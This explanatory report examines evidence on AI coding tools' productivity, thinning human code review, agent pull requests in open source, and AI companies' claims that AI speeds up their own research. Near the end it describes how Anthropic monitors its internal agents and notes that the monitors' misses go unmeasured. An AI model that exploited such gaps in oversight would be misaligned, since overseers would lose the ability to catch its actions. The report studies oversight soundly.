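A trial that times only the developer writing a change cannot show whether anyone accepted the change, read it carefully or used the result. Records of ordinary work can show some of this, and they run into 2026, so they cover newer coding agents than the published trials do. But the developers in these records chose when to start using AI, so researchers have to estimate what the same people would have done without it.

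### From lines of code to releases

GitHub, the leading site for hosting software projects, keeps a public record of each step in open-source work. Developers save their work in batches called commits, combine commits into pull requests, and occasionally publish a new version of the program, called a release. Demirer and colleagues tracked these steps for more than 100,000 developers. They used public traces and Microsoft's internal data to find out when each developer began using an AI tool.

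The economists paired each adopter with a non-adopter from exactly one year earlier who had been about as active over the preceding 12 weeks and had submitted a pull request on the matching date. People often try a new tool when they are busy, so matching on activity avoids crediting the tool with the burst of work. The comparison developers came from a year earlier because those with no visible AI use in 2025 may have been using it privately. They compared each pair 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first enthusiasm had worn off.

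| Tool | Lines changed | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Agents working alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Agents working alone | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | Not estimated |
| Sum | +1,628% | +179% | +148% | +53% | +30% |

The headline figures are rounded running totals of these rows. Commits rise by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once agents work alongside the developer, and by 180% when agents also work alone. The corresponding increases for that last stage are 50% for projects and 30% for releases. Press reports of 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases come from the same study and describe only the second row.

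To test the method, Demirer and colleagues applied it to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, was associated with a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if that entire rise reflected busy people trying new tools, most of the 109% rise for agents would remain.

The percentages are averages over individuals, so a hobbyist counts as much as a full-time engineer. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined number of commits rises by only 11%. When developers worked alongside agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. Engineers at AI companies are probably more like the most active quarter.

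The figure for releases is less reliable than the others. Most developers had published no release in the weeks before adoption, so the economists had to leave them out. Adopters of Claude Code published 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex are close to zero. The number of releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains, so a team that publishes once a month could put twice as much into each version without changing the count.

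More new programs did reach the public. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total use of each month's new apps, measured by ratings or downloads in their first three months, did not rise on Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are worse or are competing for the same limited attention. Users may also need more time to find them.

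### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

Demirer and colleagues also used the shrinking gains to estimate the elasticity of substitution that appears in the models of review. They treat software as a chain in which each step combines the previous step's output with human effort. Lines go into files, files into commits, and so on up to releases. Autocomplete only helps people write lines, so any gain at a later step must come from the steps before it. Agents also create commits and pull requests themselves, so the economists left them out of the estimate.

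They looked for two numbers that would reproduce the pattern for autocomplete. The weight of the earlier step mainly determines how much of the gain survives overall, and the elasticity determines where the losses occur. If people and code are poor substitutes for each other, most of the gain disappears at the first step, and later steps lose much less. The best fit is a weight of 0.75 and an elasticity of 0.25, so a gain that multiplies one step by G multiplies the next by (0.75 × G^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3). Applying this formula repeatedly gives the second row below.

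| | Lines | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gain | 228% | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Gain in the fitted model | Starting point | 54% | 30% | 19% | 13% | 9% |

In this model, a more than threefold increase in lines already produces nearly the maximum gain in releases possible from faster writing, and unlimited code would add less than half a percentage point. Agents working alongside the developer raised releases by 20%, about twice that maximum, so they must also have helped with later steps. The maximum applies to tools that only write code, and it rises as tools take over more of the steps. A single step is also less restrictive with the fitted weight than with the equal weights used earlier for illustration, as unlimited code would raise the next step's output by 59% instead of 26%.

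The estimate of 0.25 depends heavily on the large drop between lines and files. If we leave out lines, an elasticity of 1 fits the remaining figures about as well, and at 1 there is no ceiling. If AI tools make code longer without making it do more, part of that drop is padding, and the true elasticity is higher. Demirer and colleagues reply that with autocomplete the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion, which limits padding but doesn't rule it out. They also assume the same weight and elasticity at every step, and they call the result suggestive.

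The estimate also doesn't isolate code review. The later steps include design, testing and the decision to publish, and on many public projects one person does all of them and merges the changes without asking anyone. If a developer writes more code for the same project without joining a second one, the model counts that as a loss between two steps, even though the developer had no need to join another.

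### A company that set out to double its output

Company records make it easier to follow a code change after it is written. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told his engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The firm paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. He and colleagues obtained the firm's records for January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

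Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers used a staggered comparison, which relies on people having adopted AI in different months. Suppose Ana starts using AI in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while Ben, whose AI use does not change, goes from 20 to 24. Ana's output has grown 1.5-fold, but Ben's growth suggests that hers would have grown 1.2-fold anyway, so the estimated effect is 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25-fold. Averaging many such comparisons gives the effect of adoption, provided that adopters' output would otherwise have changed by the same proportion as their colleagues'.

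With a simple allowance for the period after the announcement, the estimate is 1.72-fold at the level of AI use reached in April 2026. With a separate allowance for every calendar month, it falls to 1.46-fold, which He and colleagues treat as their main result. Monthly allowances remove whatever affected everyone at once, such as holidays or pressure from management, but also real benefits of AI that everyone shared. If automated review sped up Ben's pull requests as well as Ana's, the method includes that speedup in the ordinary trend.

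Two stricter methods compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted. They give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The comparable averages from the simpler methods are 42% and 22%. The stricter figures may be too low, because about a third of the developers with no recorded AI use had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. Together, the results are fairly good evidence of a gain, but they leave its size uncertain.

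Developers submitted about 12% more when they first used AI, and roughly twice as many after nine months. They may have learned to use the tools better, or the tools may have improved. The researchers found a jump after each new Claude model, but also an equally large one after an invented release date in August 2025, so the company's records cannot show which explanation is right. On GitHub, the output of early adopters of Claude Code rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025, which supports the explanation that the tools improved.

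The target does not seem to have led developers to split their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and active days per month rose only from 14.1 to 15.2. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The cost per pull request therefore rose from under $2 to about $19, not counting staff time.

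Adoption raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This pattern fits the slowdown measured in large, mature projects in METR's 2025 trial, and supports the idea that AI speeds up new research code more than long-lived shared code. This company's records support at most a twofold gain, which is half the uplift from Anthropic's engineers used in the growth model.

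Microsoft's records show a gain of similar size. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 of the company's engineers over 43 weeks of 2025 and compared each engineer's output across weeks. All three authors work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot. In the weeks when engineers used Copilot most, they completed 40.5% more pull requests than in weeks when they did not use it, for the same number of hours in their code editor and browser. In weeks of moderate use, they completed 39% more.

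Busy weeks alone do not explain this result. If they did, use of Microsoft's AI assistant in programs such as Word and Excel should also have predicted more pull requests, but it did not. However, engineers may use Copilot in weeks when the work suits it and spend other weeks on harder problems, a possibility that Heilman and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out.

### Who read the extra code

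At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers' coverage rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

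The table applies these percentages to 100 pull requests in early 2025 and to the 310 that replaced them. The row for automated reviews overlaps with the other rows.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| An automated reviewer commented or approved | 19 | 260 |

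In total, people commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, roughly in line with the increase in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while that reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. The amount of careful reading per person seems to have stayed roughly constant, and the rest of the growth was in pull requests that people approved without comment or did not review at all. The number of changes that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold.

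A reviewer may read code carefully and approve it without comment, so the lack of a comment is only a rough sign of haste. Still, reviewers had twice as much to review, and better code is unlikely to explain why they commented on proportionately less of it. Review also became thinner for both AI-written and other code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, the two kinds were equally likely to get a human review.

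AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to a decision, after the researchers adjusted for author, month and size. They received about 9% more comments but no additional rounds of revision. Some of the delay may reflect harder tasks, since the company chose which changes carried the AI label and did not assign it at random.

A queue of changes also built up and then partly cleared. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with a commented human review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all changes, it peaked at about 66 hours and then came back down, largely because more changes bypassed human review. Late in the period, the company began to allow some changes to merge with only automated approval.

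At Microsoft, engineers gave more reviews in the weeks when they used Copilot heavily, so they were not writing more code by neglecting to review their colleagues' work. But Heilman and colleagues counted reviews without measuring their depth. Approvals without comments count as reviews, so the other company's reviewers would also have looked busier by that measure.

### Why steady reverts leave quality uncertain

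Developers can undo a faulty change with another pull request, called a revert. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly at the company, and an individual developer's share did not rise after they adopted AI. We might expect more reverts if lighter review had let many more bad changes through.

A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is the best response. Writing a repair is often easier. The number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He et al. could not tell whether the repairs addressed old faults or new ones.

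The researchers looked for faults in AI-written changes by tracking what developers did after merging them. In the week after merging such a change, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same codebase, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. Developers were therefore busier in general, with little sign of extra repair work. This is some reassurance about immediate faults, but the test misses repairs made by other people or after two weeks. A fault that slips past a hurried reviewer may well take longer than that to surface.

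Growth in the number of changes can also hide a decline in quality. Suppose developers revert 1% of changes, always a month after merging them. If the number of changes starts growing by 10% a month while the true revert rate rises to 1.1%, reverts will still equal 1% of the current month's changes. Even if the rate really is constant, users will encounter roughly three times as many faults when the number of changes triples.

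Code that works but is harder to maintain would not lead to reverts either. The company's records contain no data on outages, customer complaints or how easy the code is to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that they see no sudden drop in quality.

### Agents' pull requests in open source

Open-source projects let researchers follow individual agents. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* examines 33,596 pull requests by five agents, of which developers merged 71.5%. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) also reports large differences between tools:

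| Agent | Merged | Median time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | Under 1 hour |
| Devin | 53.8% | 9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 13 hours |

Copilot and Devin submit changes from their own bot accounts, while a change by Codex often comes from the account of the developer who requested it. That developer may have already read the code and may have permission to merge it immediately, so these figures are not a ranking of the agents by quality.

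Projects still accept agents' pull requests less often than human ones when both come from the same authors and projects, according to a study of Claude Code that *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which compares performance fixes in five projects, found that the gap arises at approval. Maintainers merged 41% of the agents' fixes and 80% of people's. Nearly all the fixes got a response from somebody other than the author, and maintainers merged about 95% of approved fixes, whoever wrote them.

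Poorer code may be one reason agents' fixes are merged less often, but trust and access also matter. Among fixes that no other person had approved, 61% of those written by humans were merged, usually by their authors, compared with 12% of those written by agents. In one project, a person's fix was merged while an agent's fix making the same deletion stalled awaiting approval.

It is hard to tell how many of these changes go unread. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the same 33,596 pull requests, but many of the projects are small and may review few changes by anyone. In projects that also had human pull requests in the sample, 71% of the agents' changes and 65% of people's got a review, often only from another program. By their counts, a person took part in the review of about 30% of agents' changes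 and 31% of people's.

Duma and colleagues found that 26% of the comments people made on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of their comments on human changes. A developer may read an agent's work before submitting it, so the absence of a recorded review does not prove that nobody checked it.

Other counts differ widely, apparently because researchers define review differently. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examines closed pull requests from more popular projects in the same collection and finds that only 11% had no human comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) follows a different collection over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged changes had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close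 to 14%, the share for human changes.

This trend is the opposite of the one at the company, where review thinned. Open-source developers may have merged agents' work freely at first and then learned to check it. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that the result depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. They also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they got used to agents. That finding and the open-source trend could both be true if more changes reach a human reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely.

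### Did review hold output back?

One reading of these records is that human review kept faster coding from producing more finished software. The other is that firms got round this limit by reviewing less. The company with the target fits the first reading in 2025, when changes queued as they came in faster than reviewers could check them. It fits the second in 2026, when the delays eased as fewer changes had to wait for human review.

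If the company had required a written human comment on 39% of changes, the original share, the comments its reviewers wrote would have covered about 167 pull requests for every 100 at the start, instead of 310. If it had required only some human review on 89% of changes, the limit would have been about 237. Both figures probably overstate how much a strict rule would have reduced output, because the company could have hired reviewers or given the existing ones more time. Still, they suggest that much of the increase depended on relaxing the old standard.

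The GitHub figures are weaker evidence that review holds output back, because too many other human steps between writing code and releasing it could also explain why releases rose much less than code. Limited attention is clearer among open-source maintainers. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a hand-checked sample of rejected agent pull requests, in which the main reasons for rejection included duplicates, failing tests and reviewers abandoning the request. Such maintainers have little reason to lower their standards for a stranger's agent, and they lose nothing by ignoring its request.

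For code that a company writes for itself, the second interpretation fits better. Managers can decide that fewer changes need human review, and at this company they did so within a year. Human review therefore limits the pace of development only as long as a company keeps its review rules. The time saved is easy to measure, but the harm from reviewing less depends on faults that the company had not yet found. That harm is probably smaller for this firm, which sells customer support software, than for a company that trains AI models.

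## What AI companies report about their own development

The internal records of companies that train AI models would be the most direct evidence on the feedback loop, but outsiders see very little of them. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic and OpenAI both released detailed figures in 2026, and in November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic.

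### Share of code, lines, uplift and pace

The companies' figures mix four quantities that are easy to confuse. AI's share of code is the percentage of merged lines that AI wrote. Lines per engineer is the number of lines each engineer merges, whether a person or an agent wrote them. Uplift is how many times more a person produces with AI than without it. The pace of progress is how fast a company's models improve, for instance in points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

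Suppose a company has enough chips for 50 experiments a month, about two of which lead to a better model. Its researchers already have far more ideas than they can test when they start using coding agents.

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of merged code | 0% | 90% |
| Lines merged per engineer per day | 100 | 800 |
| Uplift | 1 | 4 |
| Experiments per month | 50 | 50 |
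| Improvements to the model per month | 2 | 2 |

The engineers use the time they save to build dashboards, tidy old code and prepare experiments that can't run until chips are free. They produce four times as much, and a lot of it is useful, but the models improve no faster because the company was already short of chips. The models would improve faster only if the agents also helped the researchers choose better experiments or get the same answers with fewer chips.

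### Anthropic's figures on code and output

According to internal data in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, a figure that the technology news site The Decoder used in its headline. That estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only lines merged to production.

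The 80% figure does not fit neatly with the eightfold rise in lines merged per engineer. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now, the 20% not attributed to Claude comes to 160 lines a day. Engineers would then be writing more code by hand than they did before Claude wrote most of it, which is hard to believe. Favaro and Clark explain that their records miss some of Claude's work and that the remaining lines include files generated by other programs. Claude's share of the code that somebody had to write is therefore probably well above 80%.

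Favaro and Clark say that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. They add that Anthropic does not reward people for the number of lines they write. That removes one motive for padding the code, but agents may still write longer code than people do.

The fourfold uplift used in the growth model is the median answer to a poll of 130 people across Anthropic's research teams in March 2026. Respondents estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Limiting the question to those projects should exclude the dashboards that nobody would otherwise have built. Favaro and Clark still expect the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question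 and METR's research had shown that developers can overestimate their gains.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had used an earlier survey of its staff as evidence. METR found that the survey revealed little about the overall risk, and objected to its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

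Some of Claude's output is work that people would never have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Doing four years of work in a month would be a 48-fold uplift, but Anthropic is unlikely to have paid someone to spend four years on those errors, so the fixes were worth less to it than the time estimate implies.

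### Review at Anthropic

Favaro and Clark write that human code review has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic as the volume of code grows. They give no waiting times or count of unreviewed changes, so it is unclear whether review delays the next model or mainly frustrates engineers. They describe a similar problem outside engineering, where staff using AI produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Choosing among these also takes human time, which faster code review would not reduce.

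Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed code change before it can be merged. The company ran its automated reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs when they were introduced.

This test doesn't show that Claude could replace human reviewers. Suppose a codebase acquires 100 bugs, people catch 60, and the other 40 cause incidents. An automated reviewer that catches a third of the 40 brings the incidents down to about 27. If the company then stops human review, and the automated reviewer also catches only a third of the other 60, about 67 bugs reach users. It may do much better on those 60, since bugs that people catch are probably easier to see, but the test can't measure this because an analysis of past incidents includes only the bugs that people missed.

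Favaro and Clark also do not report a false alarm rate. They attribute the faulty code to Anthropic's engineers, so the test provides little evidence of how well Claude spots mistakes in code it wrote itself.

Claude's code seems to be getting better. Many of Anthropic's staff think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though some disagree. On the most open-ended problems, Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to find the debugging setting responsible. Favaro and Clark estimate that a person would have needed two to three days.

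Claude itself judged a session successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no correction. Users who check an agent's work less carefully will correct it less often, so lighter review could raise the success rate even if the code stayed the same.

### What it means for Claude to lead 26% of the work

In September Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index. The index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does everything. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. For example, an engineer with slow training code might tell an AL3 agent which logs to read and which fixes to try. With an AL4 agent, the engineer would only need to ask for faster code and then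 check the result.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3, the level at which Claude collaborates, or above, so Claude collaborated on roughly another two thirds. None of the work Anthropic measured reached AL5.

Anthropic took its evidence from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. The rise from under 1% may also exaggerate how much changed in six months. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised a large number of them to AL4 at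 once.

The 26% can't be converted into a pace of progress, and it isn't AI's share of the credit for new models. If it refers to hours of human work, and Claude's lead frees people from those hours entirely, then by Amdahl's law the whole job would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), a 35% increase in speed rather than 26%. The supervision that AL4 still requires would lower that figure, and the help that Claude gives at AL3 would raise it, perhaps by a lot, but the index measures neither effect.

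People mostly still choose the goals, but Favaro and Clark report a test of whether Claude is learning to choose them too. They found 129 moments between January and March 2026 when an Anthropic researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took a detour. Several Claude models received the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, given the session's outcome, judged whether the proposed step was better than the researcher's. It rated the model's step better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

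But the researcher had made some kind of mistake at every one of those moments. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a researcher makes a mistake at one moment in ten, a model that always decided in the researcher's place would choose a better step about 24% of the time. The results are more encouraging for a tool that offers a second opinion, provided the researcher can tell when to take it.

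Favaro and Clark expect progress to compound even if Claude never acquires good judgement. They argue that brilliant new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. People who spend all their time setting directions can then steer much more work. This is a good reason to expect faster progress, but a weaker reason to expect it to keep compounding, because the few people who set directions would then limit the pace.

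### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI claimed in September to have an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn (*Research acceleration*, 2026). It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide when to scale up a system.

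The intern often needs human help. Over the preceding six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI does not distinguish a one-line hint from an hour of help, so the figure does not show how much time people spent on each task. An AI classifier determined which tasks had succeeded, and by that measure success rates generally rose between January and July.

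By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so four agents that run for two hours each add up to one, whether or not they solve the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A minority of heavy users may account for much of the agent time. The median researcher's daily agent usage was worth more than $600 at OpenAI's public prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth.

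The hundredfold growth in the share of OpenAI's research compute used by internal coding agents is hard to interpret without the starting level. If the share rose from 0.01% to 1%, nearly all the chips would still be doing what they did before, but a rise from 0.5% to 50% would transform the company's research.

Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer requests for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its advice sessions, which suggests that agents have removed a small but real obstacle. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, though it also had far more compute. High-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of the text that agents produce. This is consistent with people still doing the planning, but the amount of text is a poor measure of planning, since the decision to cancel a bad experiment can take one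 line.

OpenAI says the overall pace of its research probably will not keep up with these numbers, and that the likely bottlenecks are compute and the tasks hardest to automate.

### Evidence that the pace has doubled

METR's November report is the best evidence so far on the pace of improvement. Its researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff and saw data on training, compute and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

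The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress on that index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that this was not due to faster growth in Anthropic's training compute. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

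Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 10 points, the models would have gained 12 points without it, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In informal Slack polls, staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the estimate from a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company. If labour makes up a third of research inputs, even a real twelvefold gain in productivity would raise total research effort only 2.3-fold.

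Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up had been lower than METR's, whose figure includes newer models that the public cannot use. Anthropic estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up in the document accompanying its Haiku 5.5 model. About six weeks before METR's report, it estimated at least 1.5-fold in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In that same period, the share of work led by Claude had risen from almost nothing to a quarter, a far steeper rise than in any estimate of the speed-up.

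Several observers had expected less. In May, Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress much. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The low end of METR's range is 1.3, so Greenblatt may yet be nearly right, but METR's central estimate is well above his prediction.

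There are still reasons for doubt. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress since then look fast. And people who look only at public models can argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump. If the index normally rises by 10 points a year and one new method adds another 10, progress doubles that year but returns to 10 points the next. The unreleased models continue the steeper trend, which thezvi thinks rules this out, but they cover only a few months.

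Even a lasting doubling would not show that the acceleration sustains itself. In the earlier growth model, feedback well below the threshold would eventually make algorithmic efficiency grow 2.3 times as fast, and METR's result may require a speedup nearly that large. If extra compute supplied 5 of the original 10 points a year and still supplies 5, the contribution from better algorithms must have risen from 5 points to 15. If AI accounts for 8 of those 15, algorithmic progress is about 2.1 times as fast as it would be without AI. The split between compute and algorithms is invented for illustration, and a different one would change the result. Anthropic's supply of chips and staff also kept growing, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without such growth.

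The report suggests that partial automation can speed up AI development considerably. Staff told METR that AI contributes to research mainly as an assistant, and that fully autonomous contributions play a small part so far. The pace of development rose despite the code review bottleneck that Anthropic described in June. Anthropic may have reviewed code less carefully, or most of the valuable changes may have needed little review. METR saw no major obstacle that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but it said it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

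### Who checks the figures, and who profits

Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion when it published its June figures (Fortune, 2026). By November it was planning to list its shares within weeks, in what could be the largest stock offering ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Evidence that its models help build better ones is likely to attract investors.

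The companies also warn that the same progress is dangerous. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's post appeared at the same time as an essay in which its chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Such warnings may be sincere and still advertise how powerful the models are. Anthropic also has a reason to report slow progress, since its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed. So the companies' figures may not all err on the high side.

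METR provides an incomplete outside check. It takes no payment from AI companies, but they have given it free access to their models. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR's researchers disagreed about some of the data.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the deletions make the report harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says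 Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its own employees'. Their findings will be more useful if they can publish the evidence behind them.

### Figures that would settle more

Cunningham and colleagues name three kinds of company data that would most reduce the uncertainty. The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies, which alone can determine whether the feedback passes the threshold. The second is how the companies divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI assistants. The third is direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced. That share would be more informative than the share of code AI wrote, because a good idea that takes ten lines can matter more than a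 million lines of cleanup.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of research spending, the part that pays for machines rather than people. This share should rise if AI is taking over researchers' work. It also rises when a company buys more chips for experiments, so companies need to account separately for what they spend on running AI assistants. Based on OpenAI's figures, the median researcher's agents would cost $600 a day at public prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days, though OpenAI probably pays less to run its own models.

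Chan and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up AI capabilities more than safety work. Anthropic has published a small amount of data on this. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety. For the part of that research that AI carried out, the figure was 12%. One week of data is not enough to show a trend, and some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

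It remains an open question whether human oversight can keep up with faster development. The customer support firm that doubled its pull requests recorded how many changes a person reviewed and how many received a written comment. AI companies could publish the same two numbers every quarter, along with how long changes wait for review and how many serious faults are found later. If a company's pace doubled while people still read the same share of its important changes, that would be strong evidence that faster development is compatible with human review.

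Anthropic reports on how it monitors its AI agents as they work. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A program checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another program reviewed the agents' work afterward and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person. These numbers cover only what the monitors caught, so people would have to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts to estimate what the monitors missed.

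## Research loops in which automated tests stand in for reviewers

People at Anthropic read only a tiny share of what the company's agents do. That may be enough for some kinds of research, because a program can measure whether a change has helped. A language model proposes a change to code, a fixed test scores the new version, and the system saves promising versions as starting points for later rounds. Thousands of proposals can go through this loop before a person reads any of them.

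### One round with numbers

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works this way. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts the system may change, and writes a function that scores any version. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) gives the example of a program that trains a model to classify images.

The system takes a version from its database that classifies 86.2% of images correctly. Its score is 0.624, the average of that accuracy and a second measure of its predictions. The system prompts a language model for an idea, giving it this version and another that scored 0.513. The model suggests using six processing blocks instead of three and adding weight decay, a standard way to stop a classifier from fitting its training images too closely. The system makes the edits, trains the new classifier and runs the scoring function.

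Suppose the new version scores 0.650. It goes into the database, and a later round may start from it. A version that scored only 0.600 might also lead to a better one, so the system keeps some variety instead of always building on the current best.

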